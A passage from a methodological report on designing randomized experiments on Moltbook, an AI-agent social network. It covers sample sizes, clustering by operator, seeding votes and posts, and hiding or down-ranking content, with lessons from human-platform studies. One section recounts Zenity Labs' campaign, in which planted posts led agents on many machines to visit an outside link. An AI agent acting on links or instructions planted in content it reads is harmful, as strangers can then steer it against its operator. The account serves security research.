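But they can read older ones. Aronow and Samii mention treatment effects that carry over from one period to the next as another form of interference. Suppose agents in the phrase example respond to what their contacts saw the day before, and the researcher flips a coin every morning to choose that day's condition. Yesterday's condition is then unrelated to today's, so contacts add 0.15 on average to both treated and untreated days, and the difference between them is again 0.20.

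Longer periods reduce the problem. With weekly coin flips, only the first day of each week depends on the week before. The average difference is about 0.46, or 0.50 without the first day of each week. But ten treated and ten untreated weeks would take almost five months, by which time most of the original agents would have stopped posting. No gap between periods is long enough if an agent saves the phrase in its memory and keeps using it.

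Activity on Moltbook has also been unstable, which makes such comparisons harder. Agents published an average of 12,176 posts a day in the week before February 25. The platform company changed its rules that day, and the average rose to 31,629 in the following week. In an experiment with only a few periods, one such jump could easily hide the effect or be mistaken for one. Using many short periods would average out the jumps better, but carry-over would again be a problem, so this design suits changes whose effects wear off within hours.

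### How many posts or agents are enough

A rule of thumb gives the number of units needed in each group:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *d* is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

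About 40% of Moltbook's posts received a comment in the first forty days. To detect a change of two percentage points, a researcher needs 16 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.02² = 9,600 posts in each group. At this autumn's rate of about 10,000 new posts a day, filling both groups would take two days. Detecting a change of one point would take four times as many posts, or about eight days.

There are fewer agents than posts. With 12,000 agents split evenly, the smallest difference the researcher could reliably detect at the same base rate is about 2.5 points. If the researcher assigns agents but counts posts, the sample size is still the number of agents, because posts by the same agent are not independent observations.

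The rule also assumes that the researcher assigns each unit separately. Agents in a cluster tend to resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation *r*, the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. Assigning whole clusters of *m* agents multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

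With 10,000 agents in clusters of 100 and an *r* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The agents provide as much information as about 1,680 agents assigned separately (10,000 / 5.95), and the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.8 to 6.8 points. Doubling the number of clusters would raise the effective number of agents to about 3,360, but doubling the size of each cluster would raise it only to about 1,830.

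The correlation causes this problem only when the researcher assigns whole clusters. If half of the agents in each cluster get the treatment, whatever the cluster's members have in common affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. But agents in the same cluster are the most likely to read one another, so randomizing within clusters increases the risk of interference.

The better choice depends on how strongly agents influence one another. In the phrase example with 10,000 agents, individual assignment has a standard error of about 0.01 but misses the true effect by 0.30. Assigning clusters of 100, with *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.05, is clearly better because it misses by only 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.02. If contacts could add only 0.01 instead of 0.30, individual assignment would miss by 0.01, and its smaller standard error would make it the better design.

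### Agents per operator

To use the design effect, a researcher has to know how many agents each person owns, and the available counts differ widely. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed at the end of January listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles by early March, and only eight of those accounts had more than one agent. They concluded that Moltbook has no coordinated operators running many agents.

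The two counts measure different things. Wiz divided all registrations by all owners at a time when a simple loop could register agents without limit, so a few people could greatly raise the average. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also describes linking an agent to a person as optional, so many registrations may have had no listed owner.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected only 108,490 profiles, a small fraction of all registrations, and counted X accounts instead of people. Anyone can open several X accounts and claim one agent with each. Of the linked accounts, 71.1% had a default picture and no description, which would fit accounts opened for this purpose. But some of these profiles may look empty because data is missing, since Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median of zero followers, while Li found that only 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had none.

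Other evidence makes it hard to believe that almost every agent has a separate operator. Besides the batches of similar agent names, Li found that 6.7% of owner accounts had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic creation. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts, matching activity times, numbered names and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. That share is only a rough guide to how many agents have a shared operator, because an agent can reply to itself without sharing an operator with any other, and separate operators can copy the same text. Still, 136 agent names published the same token-minting command 2,411 times, which looks like the work of one person or a few.

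Within that range, the number of agents per operator greatly affects how much information an experiment provides. If each operator had 88 agents running nearly the same instructions, *r* might be 0.5. Assigning by operator would then give a design effect of 44.5, and 10,000 agents would provide only as much information as about 225 independent agents. If each operator had one agent, no information would be lost. Treating linked agents as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are, so it is safer to group agents that show signs of a common operator and assign each group together. The platform company can do this better than outsiders because it has the registration records, including email addresses.

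### Many agents, few base models

When agents in an experiment share a base model, the result may not hold for agents that run on other models. Random assignment spreads each model's agents across both groups, so the shared model doesn't bias the comparison for the agents in the experiment.

Suppose 90% of the agents run on one model and the phrase raises their adoption by 8 points, while the other 10% run on a second model and don't respond. The average effect is 7.2 points. If operators later switch models until each runs half the agents, the average effect falls to 4 points, even though neither model has changed. An experiment with a million agents would have estimated the 7.2 points very precisely, but its standard error would not have accounted for this possible shift, because it reflects the number of agents and not the number of models.

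When researchers want to generalize to new models, their effective sample size is closer to the handful of models on the platform than to the thousands of agents. A new version of the most common model could also suddenly change the result. A researcher who knows each agent's model can randomize treatment separately within each model and report a separate effect for each. Outside researchers mostly can't do this on Moltbook, because so few agents name their model in their profiles. Most of the agents that name a model name Claude, but this is weak evidence about the rest, since agents running some models may be more likely to disclose which model they use.

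## Adding posts, votes and accounts

The most direct treatment is to add something to the platform, which researchers call seeding. They publish chosen posts, cast votes or create accounts, and see what follows. To make this an experiment, they decide what to add and what the control targets get instead, pick the targets at random, and choose in advance which later behaviour to count.

A researcher could upvote a random half of new posts and leave the other half alone. The researcher could then measure other agents' votes on all of these posts, what the posts' authors write next, or what agents that read the posts write elsewhere. An upvote could easily change one of these outcomes and not the others.

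The natural control for an added vote is no vote, but for an added post it is better to use a post of similar length on an unrelated subject. If a researcher posts about keeping a log of mistakes in 50 random communities and posts nothing in 50 others, a difference could come from the idea or simply from having one more post to respond to. Similarly, an added account could argue for a view in randomly chosen threads and make neutral comments in the rest. Using several accounts may not help much. In a simulation where every agent saw one planted post per round, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for four sources over one.

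### Four experiments on people

Most of what researchers know about seeding comes from human platforms. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added votes to comments on a news site. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) upvoted new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) placed comments under a post on Facebook.

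| Experiment | What the researchers added | Control | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | One upvote or one downvote on a new comment | Comments with no added vote | Other readers' votes on the comment |
| Wachs and colleagues | One or two upvotes on a new question | Questions with no added vote | The author's later questions and answers |
| Oda and colleagues | An award with a short message, from an apparent person or bot | Similar posts and comments with no award | The recipient's later activity and the response to it |
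| Donati and Song | Two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each | The same post without comments | Readers' clicks, reactions, comments and shares |

### Votes that attract votes

The news-site experiment ran for five months, during which a program gave some comments a vote as soon as they appeared. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 95,290 of the 101,281 comments were controls, so the program voted on about 6,000.

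The next person to view a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of a control comment, so a 5% chance, for example, would become 6.6%. Each extra vote could influence later viewers, and the final ratings of comments with an added upvote were 25% higher on average.

Added downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but readers who disagreed cast enough upvotes to cancel them out. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if the site's readers were generally positive.

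The upvotes could have changed readers' opinions or attracted more positive voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could partly separate the two effects because it observed the same users many times. The added votes led more people to vote, but there was little sign that they attracted especially positive people. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

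The effect appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or fun. The 6,000 treated comments were split across at least seven topics and two kinds of vote, so some of these topics may have shown no effect because they had too few comments.

### What an upvote does to its recipient

The Stack Overflow experiment instead tracked the users who posted the questions. For 121 days in 2022, a script picked new questions at random, each from a different user. The plan was to give one upvote to 4,800 questions and two upvotes to another 4,800, and to leave 24,000 as controls. The first upvote came within six hours of posting and the second two hours later.

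Within four weeks, 28.8% of users who received upvotes had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the control group. The upvotes also made users more likely to answer someone else's question (18.4%, compared with 16.3%). By twelve weeks the effect on asking had nearly disappeared, but users with upvotes were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question. A second upvote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

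An upvote on Stack Overflow shows the author that someone liked the question. It also raises the question in the site's rankings, so more people may answer it. Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of upvotes on authors' later activity could come from these extra answers. Among questions without an answer at the start, upvotes raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points and the chance that the author asked again by 2.7 points. For extra answers to explain that whole increase in asking, getting an answer would have to make an author 34 points more likely to ask again (2.7 / 7.9). In the control group, authors who got an answer were only 6.8 points more likely to ask again than those who didn't. Answers can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the effect on asking (6.8 / 34). By the same calculation, they could explain up to 65% of the effect on whether authors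 answered questions.

These calculations depend on the groups being alike at the start, but when the researchers first recorded the questions, 20.7% of those in the control group already had an answer, compared with 14.7% of those with one upvote. Wachs and colleagues attribute the gap to deleted questions, which are more often unanswered. Deletion explains little of it, though, because the two groups lost almost equal shares of their questions, 32.8% and 31.5%.

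Control questions also had more views at that point, so they may have been slightly older. If so, the unanswered ones had waited longer and were probably harder, which would make upvotes seem better at attracting answers than they were. Users had similar histories in all groups, so the effects on their later activity are more trustworthy.

It is also unclear how many further votes the added votes attracted. After four weeks, treated questions had only about 0.22 more votes than control questions, whether they had received one upvote or two. If that count excludes the researchers' own votes, other users also voted more on treated questions, but if it includes them, most of the added votes had somehow disappeared.

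Wachs and colleagues also describe two related experiments. Jiang (2025) upvoted answers by already active users, who then answered 15% more. Burtch and colleagues (2022) gave Reddit users awards, which led them to post more and to write posts more like the ones that had earned the award. In a study without random assignment, Li, Li and Zhou looked for this kind of adaptation among Moltbook's agents and did not find it.

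### Awards from people and bots

Oda and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives the award. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they used accounts that looked like either an ordinary person's or a bot's to send $1 awards to relatively inexperienced Reddit users. The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that they had won a lottery. With a control group, this made nine groups of 263 to 275 users.

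Recipients replied more often to the apparent person than to the bot, but none of the awards made them more active over the next twelve hours. Winners of the bot's lottery posted less than the control group, and in a less positive tone. The effects barely spread to others. Only moral praise from an apparent person seemed to increase the votes that recipients' later posts and comments received.

Even these few effects may be due to chance. Eight kinds of award and nine outcomes give 72 comparisons with the control group, and at the usual 5% level about 3.6 would be expected to be significant if no award had any effect. Oda and colleagues report four significant effects. They had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but give uncorrected results, and they note that the effect of moral praise is no longer significant under a stricter test.

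They also looked only at users who had replied to the award, and among them, moral praise that appeared to come from a person seemed to increase posting. But users who reply are active at that moment, while the control group includes people who had left the site for the day. The platform company can more fairly establish whether an agent saw an award or a vote, because its server can log visits by both treated and control agents.

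### Comments that influence readers

Donati and Song advertised the same post about environmental justice to about 1.05 million Facebook users. The comments under it came from real users who had responded to an earlier campaign. Showing any comments raised total engagement by 13%. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect on either. Only about 0.02% of users reacted, commented or shared, so the 43% increase amounts to roughly one more person in ten thousand.

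Each condition also used only three copies of the post, each with at most two visible comments. The result for opposing comments therefore depends on six particular comments, and a larger audience would not make them more representative.

In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation behind the post by 7.2%, so more engagement did not mean more agreement. A researcher who counts only replies on an agent platform could also mistake objections for support.

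To keep users from influencing one another, a program immediately hid each user's new comments from the other users. Everyone in a group therefore saw the same comments, but the experiment could not measure what discussion the hidden comments would have started. A researcher who wants to study that kind of discussion on an agent platform could assign whole threads to different opening comments, let the agents reply freely, and compare the threads.

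### Seeding on Moltbook so far

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the largest known seeding campaign on a live agent platform. The security firm Zenity published posts linking to a harmless page that recorded each visit. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 separate internet addresses in over 70 countries.

The campaign is good evidence that posts on Moltbook can lead agents on many separate machines to do something outside the site. The number of agents involved is less certain, because one operator can run several agents from one address and an agent's address can change between visits. The count also leaves out an unknown number of agents that read the posts but ignored the link.

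Zenity's campaign had no control group, so it can't measure an effect. Some agents may open any link they find, so a bare link might have drawn as many visits as Zenity's posts did. Zenity could have tested what the text contributed by randomly assigning some posts to carry the link without encouragement to follow it. To measure influence on later behaviour, it would also have needed to track agents that saw the posts and similar agents that did not.

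Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish variations of its posts and took this as a sign that the posts were spreading. But similar posts can have other causes, and even a real copy shows only that an idea passed from one agent to another. In laboratory tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas that agents readily adopted from a direct contact often did not spread to a further group.

A trial by the research programme Failure-First, which tested whether a new term would spread on Moltbook, had only nine posts and 20 comments.

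*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* comes closer to a controlled experiment. Sarah Wilson and colleagues placed 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and gave each a different personality, model or set of rules. The agents' average text length ranged from 9 to 261 words. However, the researchers measured only their own agents' behaviour and tested each setting on just one agent.

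The researchers could have learned about other agents with little extra work. They instructed each agent to find three posts to comment on at every visit, and each made about 400 visits, so the agents could have made as many as 15,600 comments in total. Each agent could have picked six suitable posts and commented on three chosen at random, leaving the other three as a control group.

No published experiment appears to have added posts, votes or accounts at random to a live agent platform and measured how other agents responded. Experiments on people are therefore the best available guide to designing one, but a poor guide to the size of the effects on agents.

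### Why agents may ignore votes

Votes may well matter less on Moltbook than on Stack Overflow, partly because they have less effect on what agents read. When Zenity Labs studied the site, the heartbeat instructions had agents fetch the newest posts first, an order that votes do not affect. Agents could also fetch a list of popular posts, but some posts had stayed at the top of it for more than two weeks. A new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes to enter the top ten, so one more vote would have made no practical difference.

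Agents may also pay little attention to the score. Wilson and colleagues' checklist for their agents told them to upvote what they found interesting, but did not tell them to consider a post's score before reading it or their own scores before writing. For an agent with such instructions, the score is one of many numbers in the data it downloads. Upvotes may not bring agents back to the site either. Notifications may have brought people back to Stack Overflow, but an agent on a heartbeat returns on schedule whether or not anyone has voted.

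Language models can respond strongly when they see how popular an option is. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a test modelled on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. The researchers measured how far choices moved from those made independently. Models shifted about nine times as much as people when popularity did not affect the order of the options, and about four times as much when it did. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Models designed to reason before answering generally shifted less.

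But in that test the models saw others' recommendations just before making their own. The simulation in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) also makes popularity hard to miss, since the prompt shows it alongside the posts and suggests how common engagement is. On Moltbook, an agent has to notice the score without such help. Even if added upvotes had no effect there, the agents might still be influenced by one another's posts.

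Agents' own votes also differ from people's. De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook, a discussion ten times as large as another gets only about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit it gets about ten times as many. Direct replies to the post grow in proportion to the discussion's size on both sites. An experiment should therefore count comments as well as votes.

### A design for random upvotes

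The following experiment would test whether an upvote on a new post changes how other agents respond to it and what its author does next. The platform company would have to take part, because the vote must appear almost immediately.

A post is eligible if its author has posted on at least two of the previous seven days and no post from the same operator is already in the experiment. The first condition leaves out agents that have probably stopped posting, and the second keeps one person with many agents from dominating the result. A filter also excludes accounts that act too fast to be run by a language model. It excludes posts that mint tokens, advertise or ask readers to do something, so that the experiment doesn't promote them. The filter has to run before the random draw, so that it can't treat the two groups differently.

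When an eligible post arrives, the server records the author's recent activity and then randomly assigns the post to treatment or control. Treated posts start with a score of 1 and control posts with 0. The added vote does not count towards the ranking, so any effect must begin with agents seeing the higher score. These steps should take only a few seconds because, at about 10,000 new posts a day, a post stays among the newest fifteen for just over two minutes. A vote added thirty seconds late would miss almost a quarter of that time.

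The server enrols about 430 posts a day and upvotes half of them. That is about 2% of all new posts, similar to the share on Stack Overflow. The small share limits how much attention treated posts can draw away from the controls. After two weeks, each group would have about 3,000 posts, if that many operators qualify.

There is no downvote group because downvotes are rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts in the first forty days, compared with 3,156,630 upvotes. Researchers would learn little about ordinary voting from the reaction to something as unusual as an added downvote.

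The main outcome is whether an agent with a different operator upvotes the post within 24 hours, not counting the added vote. The researcher should measure this from the server's log of votes rather than the final score, because Zenity Labs found that an agent's second upvote on a post cancels its first. An agent that returned every half hour and upvoted the post each time could leave it with no vote.

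About 46% of posts received an upvote in the first forty days. If 1,380 of the 3,000 control posts (46%) and 1,500 of the 3,000 treated posts (50%) received one, the estimated effect would be four percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 6.5. If the estimate were zero, the log of which agents downloaded each post would help researchers tell whether agents saw the score and ignored it or hardly any of them saw the post.

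The researcher also counts comments on the post and the author's posts over the next week, and measures whether those later posts resemble the upvoted one more than the author's earlier posts did. This would test the conclusions of both Feng and colleagues and Li, Li and Zhou. But the experiment is less suited to these questions, because upvotes on Stack Overflow changed authors' behaviour by about two percentage points, and an effect that small could easily go undetected with 3,000 agents in each group.

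Enrolment stops when both groups reach 3,000 posts or after four weeks, whichever comes first. Nobody on the research team compares the groups until the last outcomes are in. If they checked five times before then and stopped at the first significant difference, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%. Someone outside the team can watch for harmful posts that passed the filter and stop the experiment if necessary. The platform company has often revised its files, so it is quite possible that it will change its instructions to mention votes. If it does, the researcher should analyse later posts separately.

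The company removes each added vote after the author's week of follow-up. If it did so earlier, the author might notice the score fall, which would be a second treatment. Wachs and colleagues removed their votes several months after the experiment by deleting the accounts that had cast them. They say this left no long-term distortion, but the extra answers that the votes attracted presumably stayed on the site. Likewise, about 120 treated posts in the invented result above would still have at least one upvote from another agent only because of the experiment, and nobody could tell which posts they were.

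## Removing posts and limiting what agents see

Researchers can also test the influence of posts that agents wrote themselves by removing or hiding them. For example, a researcher might hide a popular post about keeping a log of mistakes from some agents. If those agents write about the theme less often than agents that can see the post, the post influenced its readers.

Four treatments of this kind are easy to confuse, although each estimates a different effect:

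| Treatment | What the control group gets | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a post for everyone | Comparable posts stay up | What removing a post does to its thread and its author |
| Hiding a post from some agents | The usual feed, including the post | What seeing the post does to an agent while others can also see it |
| Ranking a post lower | The post in its usual position | What a less prominent position does, including the effect of the posts that move up |
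| Slowing how often an agent may read or post | The usual limits | What reading less does to an agent, or what its silence does to others |

Exposure limiting means showing a post to fewer agents, or less often, without deleting it, for example by hiding it from some agents or ranking it lower.

### Deleting posts for everyone

To delete posts at random, a platform company has to leave up some posts that break its rules or delete some that don't. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out that posts left up could harm people and that malicious users could exploit the experiment. They instead used a natural experiment with 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022.

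A classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules against inciting violence. If the score passed a threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they chose to view all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the author. Comments just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in later behaviour at the threshold is probably an effect of hiding or deletion.

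In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, both by the people whose comments were deleted and by other participants. Hiding had no significant effect on either group. Only people whose comments were deleted received a warning, which may explain part of the difference between deletion and hiding. An agent platform could separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning by deleting some posts with a warning and others without. It could also limit the harm by randomizing only posts close to the threshold, where the decision could go either way.

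### Hiding posts from some readers

In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012), Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues hid web links from some Facebook users to measure how much the feed helped links spread. They paired each user with links that the user's friends had shared, and randomly assigned each user-link pair to treatment or control. The feed never showed the link to the user in a treated pair, no matter how many friends shared it, but showed it as usual in a control pair.

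The experiment ran for seven weeks in 2010 and included 253 million users. They shared the link in 0.191% of control pairs and 0.025% of treated pairs. Per 10,000 control pairs, the feed caused about 17 shares, and two or three more would have happened without it. Users who shared a link without seeing it in their feed often did so soon after a friend. Without the experiment, this would have looked like influence, but both may have found the link on the same website.

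Facebook assigned each pair only when it was about to display the link. This would be especially useful on Moltbook, where most agents never come across a given post. A new post stays among the newest fifteen for only about two minutes, so an agent that fetches those fifteen every half hour has a 7% chance of getting it. If reading the post raises an agent's chance of writing about its theme by 10 percentage points, hiding it would lower the average rate by only 0.7 points among agents chosen in advance, but by the full 10 among agents whose feeds were about to show it.

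Bakshy and colleagues also dropped pairs in which the user clicked the link outside the feed, such as in a private message. In treated pairs, the link was hidden from the user's feed, so the user was probably more likely to come across it elsewhere first. Users who clicked it there were probably more interested in it than most, so dropping their pairs may have lowered the sharing rate for treated pairs and made the feed look somewhat more influential than it was.

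The best-known experiment of this kind withheld posts according to their emotional tone and led to a dispute over consent. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) studied 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer positive posts in their feeds, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user.

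Removing positive posts also reduces the total number of posts users see, which could affect them whatever the tone of the posts. The control groups therefore lost a similar share of all posts, chosen at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained a positive word, users who lost 10% of positive posts should be compared with users who lost 4.68% of all posts. An experiment on agents could use the same kind of control.

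The effects were very small, at most 0.02 standard deviations. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones.

Kramer and colleagues relied only on word counts when they concluded that emotions had spread. Their program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, so "not happy" could count as positive. *Does counting emotion words on online social networks provide a window* also challenges the assumption that the emotion words in people's posts show how they feel. Users may simply have picked up one another's vocabulary. That result would still be relevant to a researcher studying whether agents adopt one another's language.

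The treatment was also weaker than the omission percentages imply, because the program decided again at every viewing whether to omit a post. If those decisions were independent, a post with a 50% chance of omission would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of appearing at least once in three viewings. An agent platform should decide once for each agent and post, as Facebook did in the experiment with links.

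### Two trials on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two more recent trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In each trial of 100,000 users, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half and showed the other half everything.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would remove it. By then many users had read it, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, a program scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Users did not noticeably change how often they visited, how much they read or how much they posted in either trial. They wrote just as many offensive posts and comments as before.

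Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding content without telling users doesn't change their behaviour. They rule out a weak treatment as the explanation because the second trial hid nearly all the offensive content. However, there was very little to hide, as only about one in 1,750 post views in that trial's control group was of an offensive post. Hiding 95% of these posts changed about 0.05% of the posts that users saw. Offensive comments were more common but still rare, at about one in 400 comment views. Users who had seen offensive content before the trial didn't change their behaviour either, though many of them may have seen it only once or twice.

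An experiment on agents should therefore withhold something they see often. Token-minting posts would have been a good choice on Moltbook in its first forty days, when they made up at least 40% of all posts, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures. Moltbook's operator could have hidden them from a random half of agents and counted how many in each half began minting.

### Ranking posts lower

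When a platform moves one post down the feed, it moves others up. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users during the 2020 US election. For a random half, Facebook lowered the rank of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The control group kept its usual feed.

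Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources with the opposite political leaning made up 7.2 percentage points of the difference, and sources with no clear leaning made up the other 10.3. The experiment therefore tested replacing like-minded posts with this mix, rather than only removing them. The replacement had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

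Two other experiments from the same election also changed what people saw without detectably changing their opinions. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Without reshares, users saw less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news.

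Other changes to the feed may have more effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to reorder, remove or add posts for 9,386 participants on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The five alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The extension did not work in mobile apps, so participants who also used their phones saw the usual feeds there.

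These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they leave out most of what would happen if everyone had the new feed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect in that case, partly because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking.

Agents may respond differently from people. A dull feed won't make an agent visit less often if a heartbeat sets its schedule. The feed may also influence what an agent writes more than what a person writes, because an agent may read little else just before it posts, while a person gets most information from elsewhere. But an agent that downloads fifteen posts may process all of them regardless of their order. In that case, lowering a post's rank would matter only if it pushed the post out of the download.

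### Whether agents' past behaviour predicts what they engage with

Nyhan and colleagues used estimates of each user's political leaning to choose which posts to rank lower. A similar treatment for agents would require them to have preferences that a platform company can predict. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook have such preferences, using about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments from January 27 to March 30, 2026. They kept only the 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments.

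They used the first nine weeks of data to predict which new communities each agent would post or comment in during the tenth. Of their nine methods, one simply recommended the most popular communities. Others recommended communities that tended to share members with those the agent had already used, or communities whose posts resembled the agent's own. In a separate test, they matched communities to the agent's profile description. They counted a success when an agent used at least one of its ten recommended communities:

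| Basis of the recommendation | Agents with a success |
|---|---|
| Communities that share members | 4.5% |
| Most popular communities | 4.4% |
| Similarity to the agent's own posts | 1.1% |
| Similarity to the agent's description | 0.4% |

Data on an agent's past behaviour therefore barely improved on predictions from popularity alone. The methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did no better for agents with a long record. Li, Han and Zhang suggest that agents may have weaker preferences than people, perhaps because many share a base model and keep little memory between visits.

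The test excluded communities that an agent had already used, though, so it would not count the clear preference of an agent that returned to the same community every day. Li, Han and Zhang also had no record of which posts each agent had seen, so popular communities may have attracted agents only because their posts appeared more often in the feed.

The platform company could test this without knowing agents' preferences. It could take posts from several communities, show them more often to a random half of agents, and compare where the two halves comment. If agents simply respond to what they see, the treated half should comment more in those communities.

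### Slowing agents down

Moltbook's server could also limit some agents to fetching the feed once every two hours, while the control group could fetch it every half hour. If each visit returns fifteen new posts, an agent in the control group gets up to 720 posts a day and a slowed agent up to 180. This comparison would show the effect of reading less of everything, but not which posts mattered. Slowed agents would also have fewer chances to write, so the researcher should compare the share of each group's posts that are about a theme, rather than the number.

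If the platform limits posting instead, the treated agents will post less, but that drop isn't evidence of influence. The researcher has to measure what other agents do when they have less to read from the treated agents, which requires assigning the limit by cluster.

The server should enforce either limit, because an agent might ignore a limit written into an instruction file. Even then, operators may restart agents that hit the limit, as Wilson and colleagues did.

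### How a hidden post can still reach an agent

An agent may unintentionally get around any of these treatments. If it read a post before the platform removed it, the agent may have saved a note in a memory file on its operator's machine, where the platform company can't delete the note. Li, Han and Zhang say that these files typically don't hold complete browsing histories, so most posts probably aren't recorded in them. But researchers can't check these private files without the operator's help.

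An agent can also bypass the ranked feed and request a post directly through the site's API, the interface programs use to exchange data with the site. Similarly, Facebook users in the emotion study could still find omitted posts on their friends' own pages. To hide a post fully, the server has to withhold it from feeds, searches, community pages and direct requests. It also has to suppress notifications about the post, as Nextdoor did in its second trial.

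Copies of a hidden post are harder to block than the post itself. Another agent may quote the post or restate its idea, and the treated agent may then read that version. A filter can catch exact copies, but removing every paraphrase would remove much of the discussion.

Researchers can measure how far actual exposure differed from assigned exposure if the server logs what each agent retrieves. For each request, the server would record the agent, the time, the posts it returned and any it withheld. Researchers could then see which treated agents got the post anyway, which control agents never got it, and which agents in either group got a copy. Li, Han and Zhang report that Moltbook does not log which posts agents see, but its server answers every request and could start logging them.

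Two experiments on people show why such a log is useful. Nyhan and colleagues tracked exposure daily and found that a technical fault had weakened their treatment on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms (2025)*, a platform replaced personalized posts with randomly chosen ones. Users who normally saw many toxic posts saw fewer, but those who normally saw the fewest saw more, about 13 compared with 10 in the control group. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts over a month, perhaps partly because they had fewer to share.

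Even a complete log shows only that an agent downloaded a post, not that its language model processed the text. If operators agree, a researcher could run a small program between each agent and the site to hide posts and record what the agent passes to its model. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for people, a browser extension that changes a Reddit page for one participant and records that person's votes and comments without sending them to Reddit.

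### When removals come too late

Suppose 2,000 agents would all read a prominent post within a day, and reading it raises an agent's chance of writing about its theme in the following week from 10% to 20%. A researcher randomly assigns half of the agents not to see the post, but the change spreads slowly through the platform's servers, so only 60% of the removals take effect before the agent first reads the post.

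In the control group, 200 of 1,000 agents (20%) write about the theme. In the treatment group, the 600 agents that missed the post have an average chance of 10% and the 400 that saw it have a chance of 20%, so 60 + 80 = 140 agents (14%) write about it. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points instead of 10 because 40% of the treatment group wasn't treated.

The researcher can correct for this with the log, which shows that 100% of the control group and 40% of the treatment group read the post:

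Effect of reading = difference in outcomes / difference in exposure = (0.20 − 0.14) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.10

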